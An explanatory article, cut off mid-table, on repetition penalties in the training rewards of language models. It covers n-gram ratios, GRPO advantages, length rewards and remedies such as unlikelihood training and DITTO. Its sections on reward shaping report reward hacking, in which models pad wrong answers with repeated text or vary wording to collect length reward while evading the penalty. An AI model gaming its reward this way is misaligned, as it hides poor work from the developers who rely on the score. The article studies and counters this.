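# Repetition penalties in the training rewards of language models: hard thresholds, graded penalties and metric gaming

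## Repeated text and how training rewards work

A repetition penalty lowers the score a language model receives in training when its text repeats itself. The model writes one piece of text at a time. It uses everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, and the software picks one and appends it. The result is usually readable, but sometimes the output falls into a loop that lasts until it reaches the length limit. Reinforcement learning, which uses a score to make some kinds of answer more likely, can also teach a model to repeat itself, because repetition is an easy way to lengthen an answer and some training schemes reward length. Many developers therefore count repeated word sequences and deduct points for them. A hard threshold deducts a fixed amount once the count passes a limit, while a graded penalty deducts more as repetition increases.

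### Degeneration and how to count it

A model asked how often to water a fern might answer, "Water the fern once a week. Keep the soil moist. Keep the soil moist. Keep the soil moist," and continue that way for several pages. Researchers call this degeneration, a term for output that ends in loops, padding or gibberish. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) also counts bland text.

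They measured the problem by using GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that period, to generate 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens (the pieces of text in which a model writes). With greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, the repetition rate was 73.66%, compared with 0.28% for human text. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations open and looks for the most probable one, gave 28.94%. Sampling at random from the model's full distribution lowered the rate to 0.22%, slightly below the human figure, but that text was incoherent and had little to do with its opening. Worthless text can therefore have a low repetition rate, which matters for any training scheme that rewards a low rate.

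Each time a language model repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the great majority of phrases they tried. Their percentages come from an old model and short passages, so they should not be applied to current systems. But models still get stuck in loops. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies small models that transcribe documents, distinguishes loops of a single token from loops of a token sequence, and either kind can continue indefinitely.

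A training program has to count repetition to penalize it. It usually counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens. Tokens are the pieces a tokenizer cuts text into, and the cuts do not always fall between words. In an example from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used piece of training software, the string " in the sky." has three words and 12 characters but becomes four tokens, the last of which is the full stop. The choice of unit therefore changes what counts as a repeated n-gram.

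From the n-grams comes the repetition ratio:

$$\text{repetition ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}$$

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) used this quantity, under the name seq-rep-n, to measure how much a model's continuations repeat. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) then made reducing it the main goal, using reinforcement learning. The ratio is zero when no n-gram occurs twice and approaches 1 as the text becomes more repetitive. It never reaches 1, because even a text that repeats a single word contains one distinct n-gram.

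The text "the cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the mat" has 12 words and therefore ten 3-grams, beginning with "the cat sat", "cat sat on" and "sat on the". Four of the ten repeat earlier ones, which leaves six distinct 3-grams and a ratio of 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. A graded penalty with a maximum of 1 subtracts 0.4 from the reward, while a hard threshold at 0.5 subtracts nothing. If the sentence appears a third time, the hard threshold subtracts more than the graded penalty, as the table shows for a hard threshold with a fixed penalty of 1.

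| Copies of "the cat sat on the mat" | All 3-grams | Distinct 3-grams | Repetition ratio | Graded penalty | Hard threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10 | 58 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

Real training software uses similar numbers. The *Reward Function* page in the manual for SWIFT, another training toolkit, describes a graded penalty that splits the text into words and counts repeated n-grams. By default, it uses 3-grams and has a maximum penalty of 1.

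### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before it. Training shifts this distribution towards responses that score well. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and that many developers of reasoning models now use, one round of training goes as follows.

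1. The software runs the same prompt through the model several times. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the responses differ. Eight per prompt is the default in Hugging Face's software.
2. A reward function gives each response a number. For a mathematics problem this can be as crude as 1 for the correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
3. The software compares each reward with the others for the same prompt and so obtains the response's advantage.
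4. An update to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one.

The comparison in the third step uses the group-normalised advantage. For response i in a group of G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G, it is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

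where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group lie from their mean. If one response out of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. Likewise, subtracting 0.4 from the reward of every response to a prompt changes no advantage. A repetition penalty therefore has an effect only when it is larger for some responses than for others.

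The formula also produces one number per response, and the update applies that number to every token in the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, contrasts this with methods that value each token separately. If a response reasons well for a page and then falls into a loop, any deduction for the loop lowers the advantage of the good page as well as the loop. The model can still learn to separate the two, but only from many samples, including some that contain the good page without the loop.

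Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation because it may bias training according to how hard each question is. Hugging Face lets users switch it off. Without it, the size of an update depends directly on the raw size of the rewards, including any penalties.

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, whereas its predecessor, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and uses that prediction. Doing without the critic saves considerable computing resources, since the critic is typically as large as the policy itself, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both methods limit the size of each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) set out the scheme, which divides an action's new probability by its old one (for a language model, an action is a token) and removes the incentive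 to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Even a large penalty therefore changes the model gradually, over many rounds.

### Extra terms in the reward, and what they invite

A reward that records only right and wrong leaves a great deal open. It says nothing about length, layout or readability. Reward shaping means adding terms to the task reward to steer what the model learns, and the repetition penalty is one such term. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, give a compact example:

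$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{len}} + \beta \cdot R_{\text{red}}$$

The first term is the task reward for a correct answer. The second depends on length. The third, which is zero or negative, penalises redundancy. It counts how often the same ten-token sequences recur within one response and lowers the reward when counts exceed a threshold, ten by default. The weight β sets the strength of this penalty relative to the other terms. The threshold applies to the number of recurrences, whereas the one in the "cat sat" example applied to a ratio, but both are hard thresholds.

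A length reward depends on how long the response is, and it may favour long or short answers. The simplest version in Hugging Face's manual gives one point per token. *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's training library, uses the term "reward shaping" for deductions when responses exceed a maximum length.

Wang and colleagues encourage longer reasoning only when the model answers incorrectly. For each problem, they set a target length by adding a desired increment to the length of the untrained model's response. A wrong answer shorter than the target loses 0.3/9000 of a point for each missing token, so one that stops 3,000 tokens early loses 0.1. A correct answer loses nothing, whatever its length. They reason that a model that fails should have tried more approaches before stopping, which would have taken more tokens.

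The weakness is easy to see. The length term counts tokens and takes no account of what they say. A model can collect the full amount by trying a new method or by writing the old one out again, and the second is often easier. This is metric gaming: improving the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Most of the literature calls it reward hacking. In a survey of the subject, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the true objective, which no one can observe directly, and r̃ for the proxy that training actually uses, and they define a proxy gap for a prompt x and a response y:

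$$\Delta(x, y) = r^{*}(x, y) - \tilde{r}(x, y)$$

Reward hacking, in their account, occurs when training systematically moves probability towards responses that maximise r̃ while r* gets worse. Under this definition, the model need not intend anything. The update raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's mean, so if padded responses scored above the mean, padding becomes more common.

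A repetition ratio is a proxy too. Changing two words in the second half of the earlier example gives "the cat sat on the mat a cat sat upon the mat". All ten 3-grams are now distinct, so the ratio drops from 0.4 to 0 and the graded penalty disappears, even though the two halves still mean the same thing. The ratio can therefore fall by the same amount whether the penalty has removed loops or only taught the model to vary its wording. Telling which has happened requires reading the responses or measuring them another way.

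The forms of gaming can also interact. A length reward encourages padding, and a repetition penalty blocks the easiest kind. The model then learns either real reasoning or disguised padding, depending on which is the easier way to earn the remaining reward. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to published training methods, presents a length-based reward and an n-gram penalty as a pair for this reason. The length-based reward favours short correct answers and penalises wrong answers less when they are long, and the n-gram penalty is meant to stop the model from lengthening wrong answers by repetition.

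### Penalties in the reward and penalties at sampling

The term "repetition penalty" refers to two different things, which people often confuse. Hugging Face's software contains both. One is a reward function, `get_repetition_penalty_reward`, which runs after the model has finished a response. It counts repeated n-grams (3-grams in Hugging Face's example) and returns a value between 0 and -1, which the trainer adds to the other rewards. The other is a generation setting, `repetition_penalty`, which acts while the model is writing. Before each token, the software adjusts the probabilities of tokens that already occur in the prompt or the text so far. Values above 1 make those tokens less likely, values below 1 make them more likely, and the default of 1 has no effect.

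The second device is a sampling penalty, which changes token probabilities while the model generates text. It doesn't change the model's weights, so returning the setting to 1 restores the old behaviour at once. The penalty in the reward does change the weights, through the advantage and the update, so whatever the model has learned from it persists when the model writes for users with no special setting.

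Sampling penalties and reward penalties also differ in what they count as repetition. The sampling penalty in Hugging Face's software applies to single tokens. It makes a second "the" less likely even in a text that never repeats a phrase, and it makes a name from the user's question less likely in the answer. An n-gram penalty in the reward does neither, because it applies only when a whole sequence recurs.

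Developers can also apply the sampling penalty during reinforcement learning, which makes it somewhat harder to distinguish from a reward penalty. The responses in each group are then sampled from the adjusted probabilities, so the penalty influences which texts the model learns from, even though the reward has no term for repetition. In a training recipe, the parameters are usually a better guide to the type of penalty than its name. A single number close to 1 suggests a sampling penalty, while an n-gram size with a maximum penalty suggests a reward term.

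## The case for a repetition penalty in the reward

Developers usually add a repetition penalty because of the incentives that the rest of the reward creates. A length reward gives copied text as much credit as a fresh attempt, so a developer who wants length without copying has to set a penalty for copying that is larger than the reward for the extra length. The same reasoning applies to any other reward that repetition raises, even one unrelated to length.

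Training against repetition is older than length rewards, though, and its first form used no reward at all.

### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training raises the probability that a language model gives to each next token in human text. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (later published as *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attributed much of the repetition in generated text to this objective. The model is trained only to continue text that people wrote, so nothing in training corrects the errors that build up when it continues its own. With greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams in their model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The bias appeared even in single predictions, where the model's most likely next token had occurred in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with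 49% for the true next token.

Their remedy adds a second loss to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here p_θ(c | x_<t) is the model's probability for token c given the text so far, and 𝒞ᵗ is the set of tokens to discourage at position t. In the token-level version, this set contains every token that has already appeared, except the correct next one. A discouraged token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only about 0.1, so the penalty is largest where the model is most likely to repeat itself.

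According to Welleck and colleagues' gradient analysis, when the unlikelihood loss has a weight of 1 and discourages a single token, the update raises the probability of every other token once the discouraged token's probability exceeds 0.5. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) treats this as a defect, because the irrelevant tokens that become more likely may themselves be repeated later.

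The sequence-level version is closer to a modern repetition penalty because it trains on the model's own output and checks for repeated n-grams, but it still works through a loss on particular tokens. The model writes a continuation, the software finds n-grams that have already occurred in it, and the loss discourages each token in those repeats at the position where it appears. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced degeneration.

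### Repetition becomes a reward

A loss on particular tokens requires someone to identify the tokens at fault. For repetition this is easy. For a property such as toxicity, which a separate classifier may score only for a whole text, it can be difficult. A reward needs just one number per text, and for this reason Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, turned to reinforcement learning. They chose repetition as the test case and set the reward at

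$$R = 1 - \text{seq-rep-4}$$

where seq-rep-4 is the repetition ratio for 4-grams. For each opening in a batch, the model wrote a continuation of up to 100 tokens by greedy decoding. The software computed R for each, subtracted the batch's mean, and raised or lowered the probability of the continuation accordingly. The comparison resembles GRPO's, except that the continuations answer different prompts.

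They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 for 5,000 updates. In the runs below, on average half the updates were ordinary training on human text, and the rest used sequence-level unlikelihood, the repetition reward, or an equal mix of the two. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text, so lower is better.

| Training of the small model | Perplexity | Repetition, greedy decoding | Repetition, sampling from the 8 likeliest tokens | Repetition, sampling from the likeliest 90% of probability |
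|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood alone | 19.44 | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Repetition reward alone (weight 3) | 19.41 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Both (reward weight 30) | 19.50 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The combination nearly eliminated repetition under greedy decoding, with almost no increase in perplexity. On the medium model, the best combined runs reduced repetition from 0.024 to 0.011. The results for the reward alone are less impressive. Its advantage over unlikelihood under greedy decoding is uncertain because the unlikelihood results varied widely over five repeats (a standard deviation of 0.033), and it did worse than unlikelihood when the model sampled from the eight most likely tokens. Under the loosest sampling, there was hardly any repetition to remove.

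Another reason for caution is that Lagutin and colleagues used the same quantity as the reward and as the main measure of success, so an improvement was almost guaranteed if the training worked at all. Perplexity can reveal damage to the model's predictions of human text, but it does not measure the quality of the new continuations. Their work established that a model can learn from a repetition reward. However, it addressed repetition left over from ordinary training, while the main argument today concerns repetition that reinforcement learning itself produces.

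### A length reward and what the model did with it

Most of the evidence for that argument comes from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* by Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025). They studied how models come to write long chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and in a long one the model tries several approaches and corrects its own mistakes. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on long solutions written by a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained it with PPO on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of problems from American high school competitions. Responses could be up to 14,336 tokens long.

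When the reward was only 1 for a correct answer, responses grew until many reached the length limit. A solution cut off there usually has no final answer, and accuracy dropped to nearly zero at some points in training. Yeo and colleagues therefore designed a reward that also depends on length, to score correct answers above wrong ones, short correct answers above long correct ones, and long wrong answers above short wrong ones. The last rule encourages the model to keep thinking when it is unlikely to be right.

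They called it the cosine reward, after the curve that connects the score at zero length, r₀, to the score at the maximum length, r_L. The formula printed in their appendix exchanges the two endpoints, contrary to the definitions in the text. With the endpoints as defined, a response of length L scores

$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

For correct answers, r₀ is 2 and r_L is 1. For wrong answers, r₀ is −10 and r_L is 0. Any response that reaches the limit scores −10.

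| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −10 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | about 1 | about 0 |
| 14,336 (cut off) | −10 | −10 |

A correct answer of any length below the limit still scores higher than a wrong one. But on a problem that the model almost never solves, nearly all its responses are wrong and fall in the right-hand column, where length alone can raise the score from −8.54 to −1.46. The model can therefore gain by padding its response, as long as it stops before the limit, since an endless loop incurs the cut-off penalty.

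At first the cosine reward made length and training accuracy more stable and improved results on other benchmarks. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively," (with the comma) less often. Yeo and colleagues used this word to estimate how often the model switched to a new approach, and they interpreted its decline, together with the repetition, as reward hacking.

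The keyword count is the weaker evidence here. In another of their experiments, described below, the frequency of "alternatively," rose while accuracy fell, because the model was abandoning good approaches too early. A falling count is therefore not a reliable sign of worse reasoning. The growth in repetition is more direct evidence, and we would expect it from the table of rewards.

When training accuracy was low, the pressure toward longer responses was greater, the model repeated itself more, and Yeo and colleagues needed a stronger penalty to control it. A fixed penalty that suits easy problems may therefore be too weak for harder ones. Yeo and colleagues suggested adjusting the penalty during training but left that for later work.

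### The charge for repeated tokens

Their penalty scans a response from left to right and records the n-grams in it. For 40-grams, which are much longer than the 3-grams common in training software, it works as follows.

1. Start with an empty record and a penalty of 0 for every token.
2. Take the 40 tokens that begin at the current position.
3. If the record already contains this sequence, set the penalty of each of the 40 tokens to −0.05.
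4. Add the sequence to the record, move one token to the right and return to step 2, until fewer than 40 tokens remain.

The first occurrence of a passage is not penalized. Step 3 sets a token's penalty to 0.05 instead of adding 0.05 for each repeat, so a token in several overlapping repeats is penalized only once. If the model writes a paragraph of 100 tokens and later copies it exactly, all 100 tokens of the copy are penalized, for a total of 5 points. A copied passage of 39 tokens incurs no penalty if the tokens on either side differ from those around the original.

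The length reward for a wrong answer rises by 10 points as the answer grows from zero to the maximum of 14,336 tokens, an average of about 0.0007 per token. The rate peaks at about 0.0011 per token halfway along. The repetition penalty of 0.05 per token is roughly 70 times the average and 45 times the peak. Growing a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens adds about 7 points to the length reward, but if every added token belonged to a repeated 40-gram, the penalties would total 358.

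The ratio depends on the response length limit. In a separate experiment, Yeo and colleagues kept the penalty at −0.05 and limited responses to 2,048, 6,144 or 14,336 tokens. The same 10 points then amount to about 0.005, 0.0016 and 0.0007 per token, so the penalty ranges from 10 to 70 times the average gain. The model did best with the middle limit. Yeo and colleagues thought it would need more training to make use of the largest one, so the result is weak evidence about the penalty itself.

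A test of the penalty compared two models trained with the cosine reward, one with the penalty and one without. The penalised model wrote shorter responses and did better on the benchmarks, which included mathematics, science and general knowledge. This is the central result in favour of the penalty, because the better scores suggest that the model was not just giving up sooner. But it comes from one run per condition, and the paper presents it in charts without exact figures, so the size of the benefit remains unclear.

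Results from a second model give some support to combining the cosine reward with the repetition penalty. After fine-tuning on long solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed when Yeo and colleagues trained it with the plain reward. With the cosine reward and the penalty, its average over four benchmarks rose from 47.3 to 49.7. Yeo and colleagues introduced both changes at once, so the comparison cannot show how much the penalty contributed.

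An n-gram penalty only discourages exact copying, so it does not stop a model from lengthening its responses in other ways when the reward favors length. In one run, Yeo and colleagues reversed the rule for correct answers so that short ones earned 0 and long ones earned 10, and gave wrong answers 0 at any length. Responses grew much longer and the model became less able to finish within the limit, even though the n-gram penalty applied throughout.

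### Where to place the charge

Yeo and colleagues found the penalty most effective when they applied it to the repeated tokens themselves instead of deducting a single sum from the whole response. PPO makes this possible because it can give each token its own advantage. They modified the calculation so that each type of reward has its own discount factor γ:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \sum_{m} \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,\,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

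Here r_{m,t+l} is the reward of type m that arrives l tokens after token t, and V(s_t) is the critic's prediction. The discount factor determines how much later rewards affect a token's advantage. With a repetition discount of 1, a sound reasoning step receives the full penalty for a loop that begins 1,000 tokens later. At 0.999 it receives 37% of the penalty, and at 0.99 almost none. Lower values therefore concentrate the penalty on the loop and reduce it for the reasoning that came before.

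The correctness reward needs the opposite treatment, since an early step may be what makes the final answer possible. Yeo and colleagues tried several combinations, with these results in percent correct:

| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
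| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the correctness reward with a factor of 0.99 left the model below its starting point on all four benchmarks. "Alternatively," became more frequent in this experiment because only tokens shortly before the answer received much credit, and the model dropped any approach that did not work immediately.

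The case for discounting repetition is weaker across all four benchmarks than on MATH-500 alone. A discount factor of 0.999 was better than 1 on three of the four, but 0.99 was worse than 1 on three of the four. Yeo and colleagues nonetheless used 0.99 in most of their other experiments, including the comparison with and without the penalty. The runs behind the table were also shorter, with 4 responses per problem instead of 16. Because the model began to exploit the length reward only after considerable training, the table may understate the benefit of a well-placed penalty.

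Discounting may also weaken the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalties that count against any one token total at most 5 points, however long the loop. The length reward is not discounted and can exceed 5 points over several thousand tokens, so the token that begins a very long loop may still receive a positive net reward. With a factor of 0.999, the limit is 50 points, which might partly explain why the milder discount did better, though nobody has tested this directly.

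### Length rewards without a penalty

Not every length reward leads to runaway repetition. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers at all. A response earned a point if it contained a valid mathematical expression in the required answer box, and up to one more for its length. With x as the length divided by the maximum, the length term was

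$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - 2x)^2 & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 1 - 2(2x - 1)^2 & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The reward rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length and then falls to −1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% accuracy over three benchmarks with this reward, compared with 53.0% with a reward based on correct answers. The length-based reward had no n-gram penalty. To check for repetition, Xin and colleagues measured the longest repeated string in each response relative to the response's length. This ratio dropped sharply after 15 training steps and stayed low.

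This is a counterexample to the claim that any reward for length needs a repetition penalty. The shape of the reward curve is probably much of the reason. Growing from 40% to 50% of the maximum length adds only 0.04 to the reward, and further growth lowers it, whereas the cosine reward for wrong answers keeps rising almost to the length limit. A developer can thus remove much of the incentive to pad by changing the length reward itself.

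However, the drop in repetition is weaker evidence than it appears. Early in training, the repetition came mainly from formatting errors, in which the model wrote one answer box after another. These errors also disappeared under the correctness reward, so the length reward is unlikely to explain their disappearance. The measure also reflects only the longest repeated string, so a response with many shorter repeats could still score well.

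Xin and colleagues give an example of such repetition. A problem about two dog walkers asked for a nonzero number of dogs, but their model derived x = 0. It then wrote that it would solve the problem step by step again, set up the same equation, obtained 0 and started over. They acknowledge that models may exploit the length reward in this way. Advocates of a penalty describe this same situation, in which the model has no route to the right answer but can still earn reward for length.

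When Xin and colleagues rewarded responses in proportion to their length, as well as for correct answers, 52.9% of responses reached the length limit by step 54. Removing the downward half of their own reward curve had a similar effect. A length reward that peaks early may therefore not need a repetition penalty, at least over a short training run, but one that rises nearly to the limit needs some restraint.

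Developers still pair the two terms, as in the 2026 recipe by Wang, Yan and colleagues and in *Logics-STEM* (2026), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model for science and mathematics. *Logics-STEM* gives a correct answer the full length score of 1, while a wrong answer's score rises from 0 to 1 as its length increases from a minimum to a maximum. It then multiplies the score by a factor ρ, between 0 and 1, that depends on the n-gram repetition rate.

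Multiplying the length reward by ρ penalizes repetition more gently than Yeo and colleagues' design, because it can shrink the reward but never push it below zero. Suppose ρ is 1 minus the repetition rate and the minimum length is zero. A wrong answer that repeats its full text once then doubles its length score but roughly halves ρ, so it gains almost nothing. If the minimum length is above zero, doubling the text more than doubles the length score, so copying could still raise the reward slightly.

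### Repetition without a length reward

Audio captioning, in which a model describes a sound recording in one sentence, shows that the argument does not depend on length. Ahn, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, rewarded captions according to CLAP, a model that measures how well a text matches a sound. Such rewards can favour particular words so strongly that the captioning model writes them again and again. The penalty is the simplest possible count:

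$$P = 0.1 \times (\text{number of words} - \text{number of distinct words})$$

They subtract P from the caption's gain in CLAP score over a baseline caption, and set the result to zero if it is negative.

An experiment on AudioCaps, a standard collection of recordings with captions, compared the CLAP reward alone with the penalised version. With the penalty, a score for fluency errors fell from 0.83 to 0.08 (lower is better), and Fense, which combines fluency with similarity in meaning to human captions, rose from 0.12 to 0.51. Neither measure counts repeated words directly, so these results are stronger evidence of better text than a lower repetition ratio would be. This experiment is also the clearest numerical comparison of a reward with and without a penalty in this group of studies.

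Counting repeated words suits short captions better than long reasoning. One caption from their final model, "Wind is blowing hard and an aircraft engine is running", loses 0.1 for its second "is". In a solution of several thousand words, nearly every word would be a repeat, so the penalty would mainly penalize length.

The penalised model still did slightly worse than a captioning model trained without reinforcement learning, which had a fluency error score of 0.02 and a Fense score of 0.56 on the same data. By these measures, the penalty repaired damage that the CLAP reward had caused. The complete system, which adds a language model's ratings of each caption to the reward, came close to the model without reinforcement learning on both scores. Human raters scored the complete system's captions higher than that model's, with 4.53 out of 5 against 4.37 for naturalness and 3.82 against 3.64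 for relevance to the sound.

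## The case for treating repetition at its source

A repetition penalty in the reward makes looping responses less likely, whatever caused the loops. The alternative is to find and remove the cause by changing the training data, the training objective or how the software picks tokens. The argument for this is that the penalty acts only on loops that appear in responses sampled during training, and may leave the underlying weakness in place.

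### Each repeat makes the next one likelier

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time a model repeats it. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by copying a sentence up to 100 times, feeding the copies to a model and recording the probability of every token in every copy. With "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They used a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 random strings of tokens.

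After a single repeat, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities then rose with almost every further copy until they levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, but the probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it falls into loops so easily. Random sampling often breaks the pattern before it becomes strong.

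Xu and colleagues suspected that the model learns to copy whatever followed the same words earlier. To counteract this, they developed a training method called DITTO, which uses artificial loops. The software picks a sentence from the training text and repeats it until it fills the model's input. For token l in repeat n, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\Bigl(1 - \bigl|P_\theta(x_{n,l}) - \lambda\, P^{*}_\theta(x_{n-1,l})\bigr|\Bigr)$$

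where each probability depends on all the text before the token. P* is the probability of the same token in the previous copy, which the update treats as a fixed number. With λ at 0.5, the loss is lowest when each copy is half as probable as the one before. If "oranges" has a probability of 0.8 in one copy, the target is 0.4 in the next. Half of the training updates use this loss and the other half use ordinary text, so that the model can still repeat a name or a technical term where it belongs.

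The table gives the results under greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | | |

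Unlikelihood training removed far more repetition than DITTO, but its continuations often had little to do with the opening, and human raters preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to the unlikelihood model, the probabilities it assigned to them still rose with each copy. The model produced fewer loops but was still prone to continue one that had started. With DITTO the probabilities fell, but this result is less impressive because DITTO trains on exactly this kind of input.

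### Repetition in the training data

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) examined whether repetition in models' output originates in their training text. They sorted the text in each of five datasets by its share of repeated 2-grams, split each dataset into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

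Repetitive texts may also differ from others in subject or style, so the correlation does not prove that repetition is the cause. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they used the full datasets but hid repetition from the model during training. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention. For each n-gram that occurred more than once, they blocked attention to all its occurrences with a probability of 0.6. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows repeated 2-grams under greedy decoding.

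| Training | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw (legal texts) | OpenWebText2 (web pages) | Perplexity on Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% | 51.74% | 73.96% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 38.82% | 63.43% | 23.50 |
| Repeated n-grams hidden | 9.78% | 10.15% | 25.24% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.56% | 2.77% | 4.53% | |

Hiding repeated n-grams reduced looping far more than hiding random tokens, which helped a little. This is good evidence that models learn to loop partly from ordinary, legitimate repetition. But perplexity rose by almost 30%, because much of that repetition is useful. Removing all repetition from the training data would remove the useful repetition too. In a sample of 300 cases of repetition from Wikitext-103, about half served a grammatical purpose and another quarter came from the subject of the text, as when an article about generals keeps using the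 word "generals".

The choice of fine-tuning data may be a more practical remedy. Without fine-tuning, 47.79% of the 2-grams in the output of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with 5.54% repeated 2-grams, reduced this to 15.08%. Fine-tuning instead on instruction data built from Wikitext-103, with 10.31% repeated 2-grams, raised it to 54.10%, so the instruction format alone did not prevent loops. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to repetition. In OPT, another family of models from Meta, repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and only slowly after that.

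Li and colleagues also ran DITTO, but it reduced repeated 4-grams only from 32.64% to 28.34%, whereas Xu and colleagues had seen them fall by half. The models and training set-ups differed, and it is unclear which difference mattered. DITTO's benefit is therefore less certain than its original results suggest.

### Why reasoning models loop

Many chat models now loop rarely, but severe looping has returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times. They chose this strict test because shorter n-grams and lower counts flagged responses that simply reused a mathematical expression.

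Looping depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. A temperature of 0 is greedy decoding, and a temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping largely disappeared at higher ones. At temperature 0, small models looped more than large ones from the same family:

| Model | Share of responses that loop at temperature 0 |
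|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
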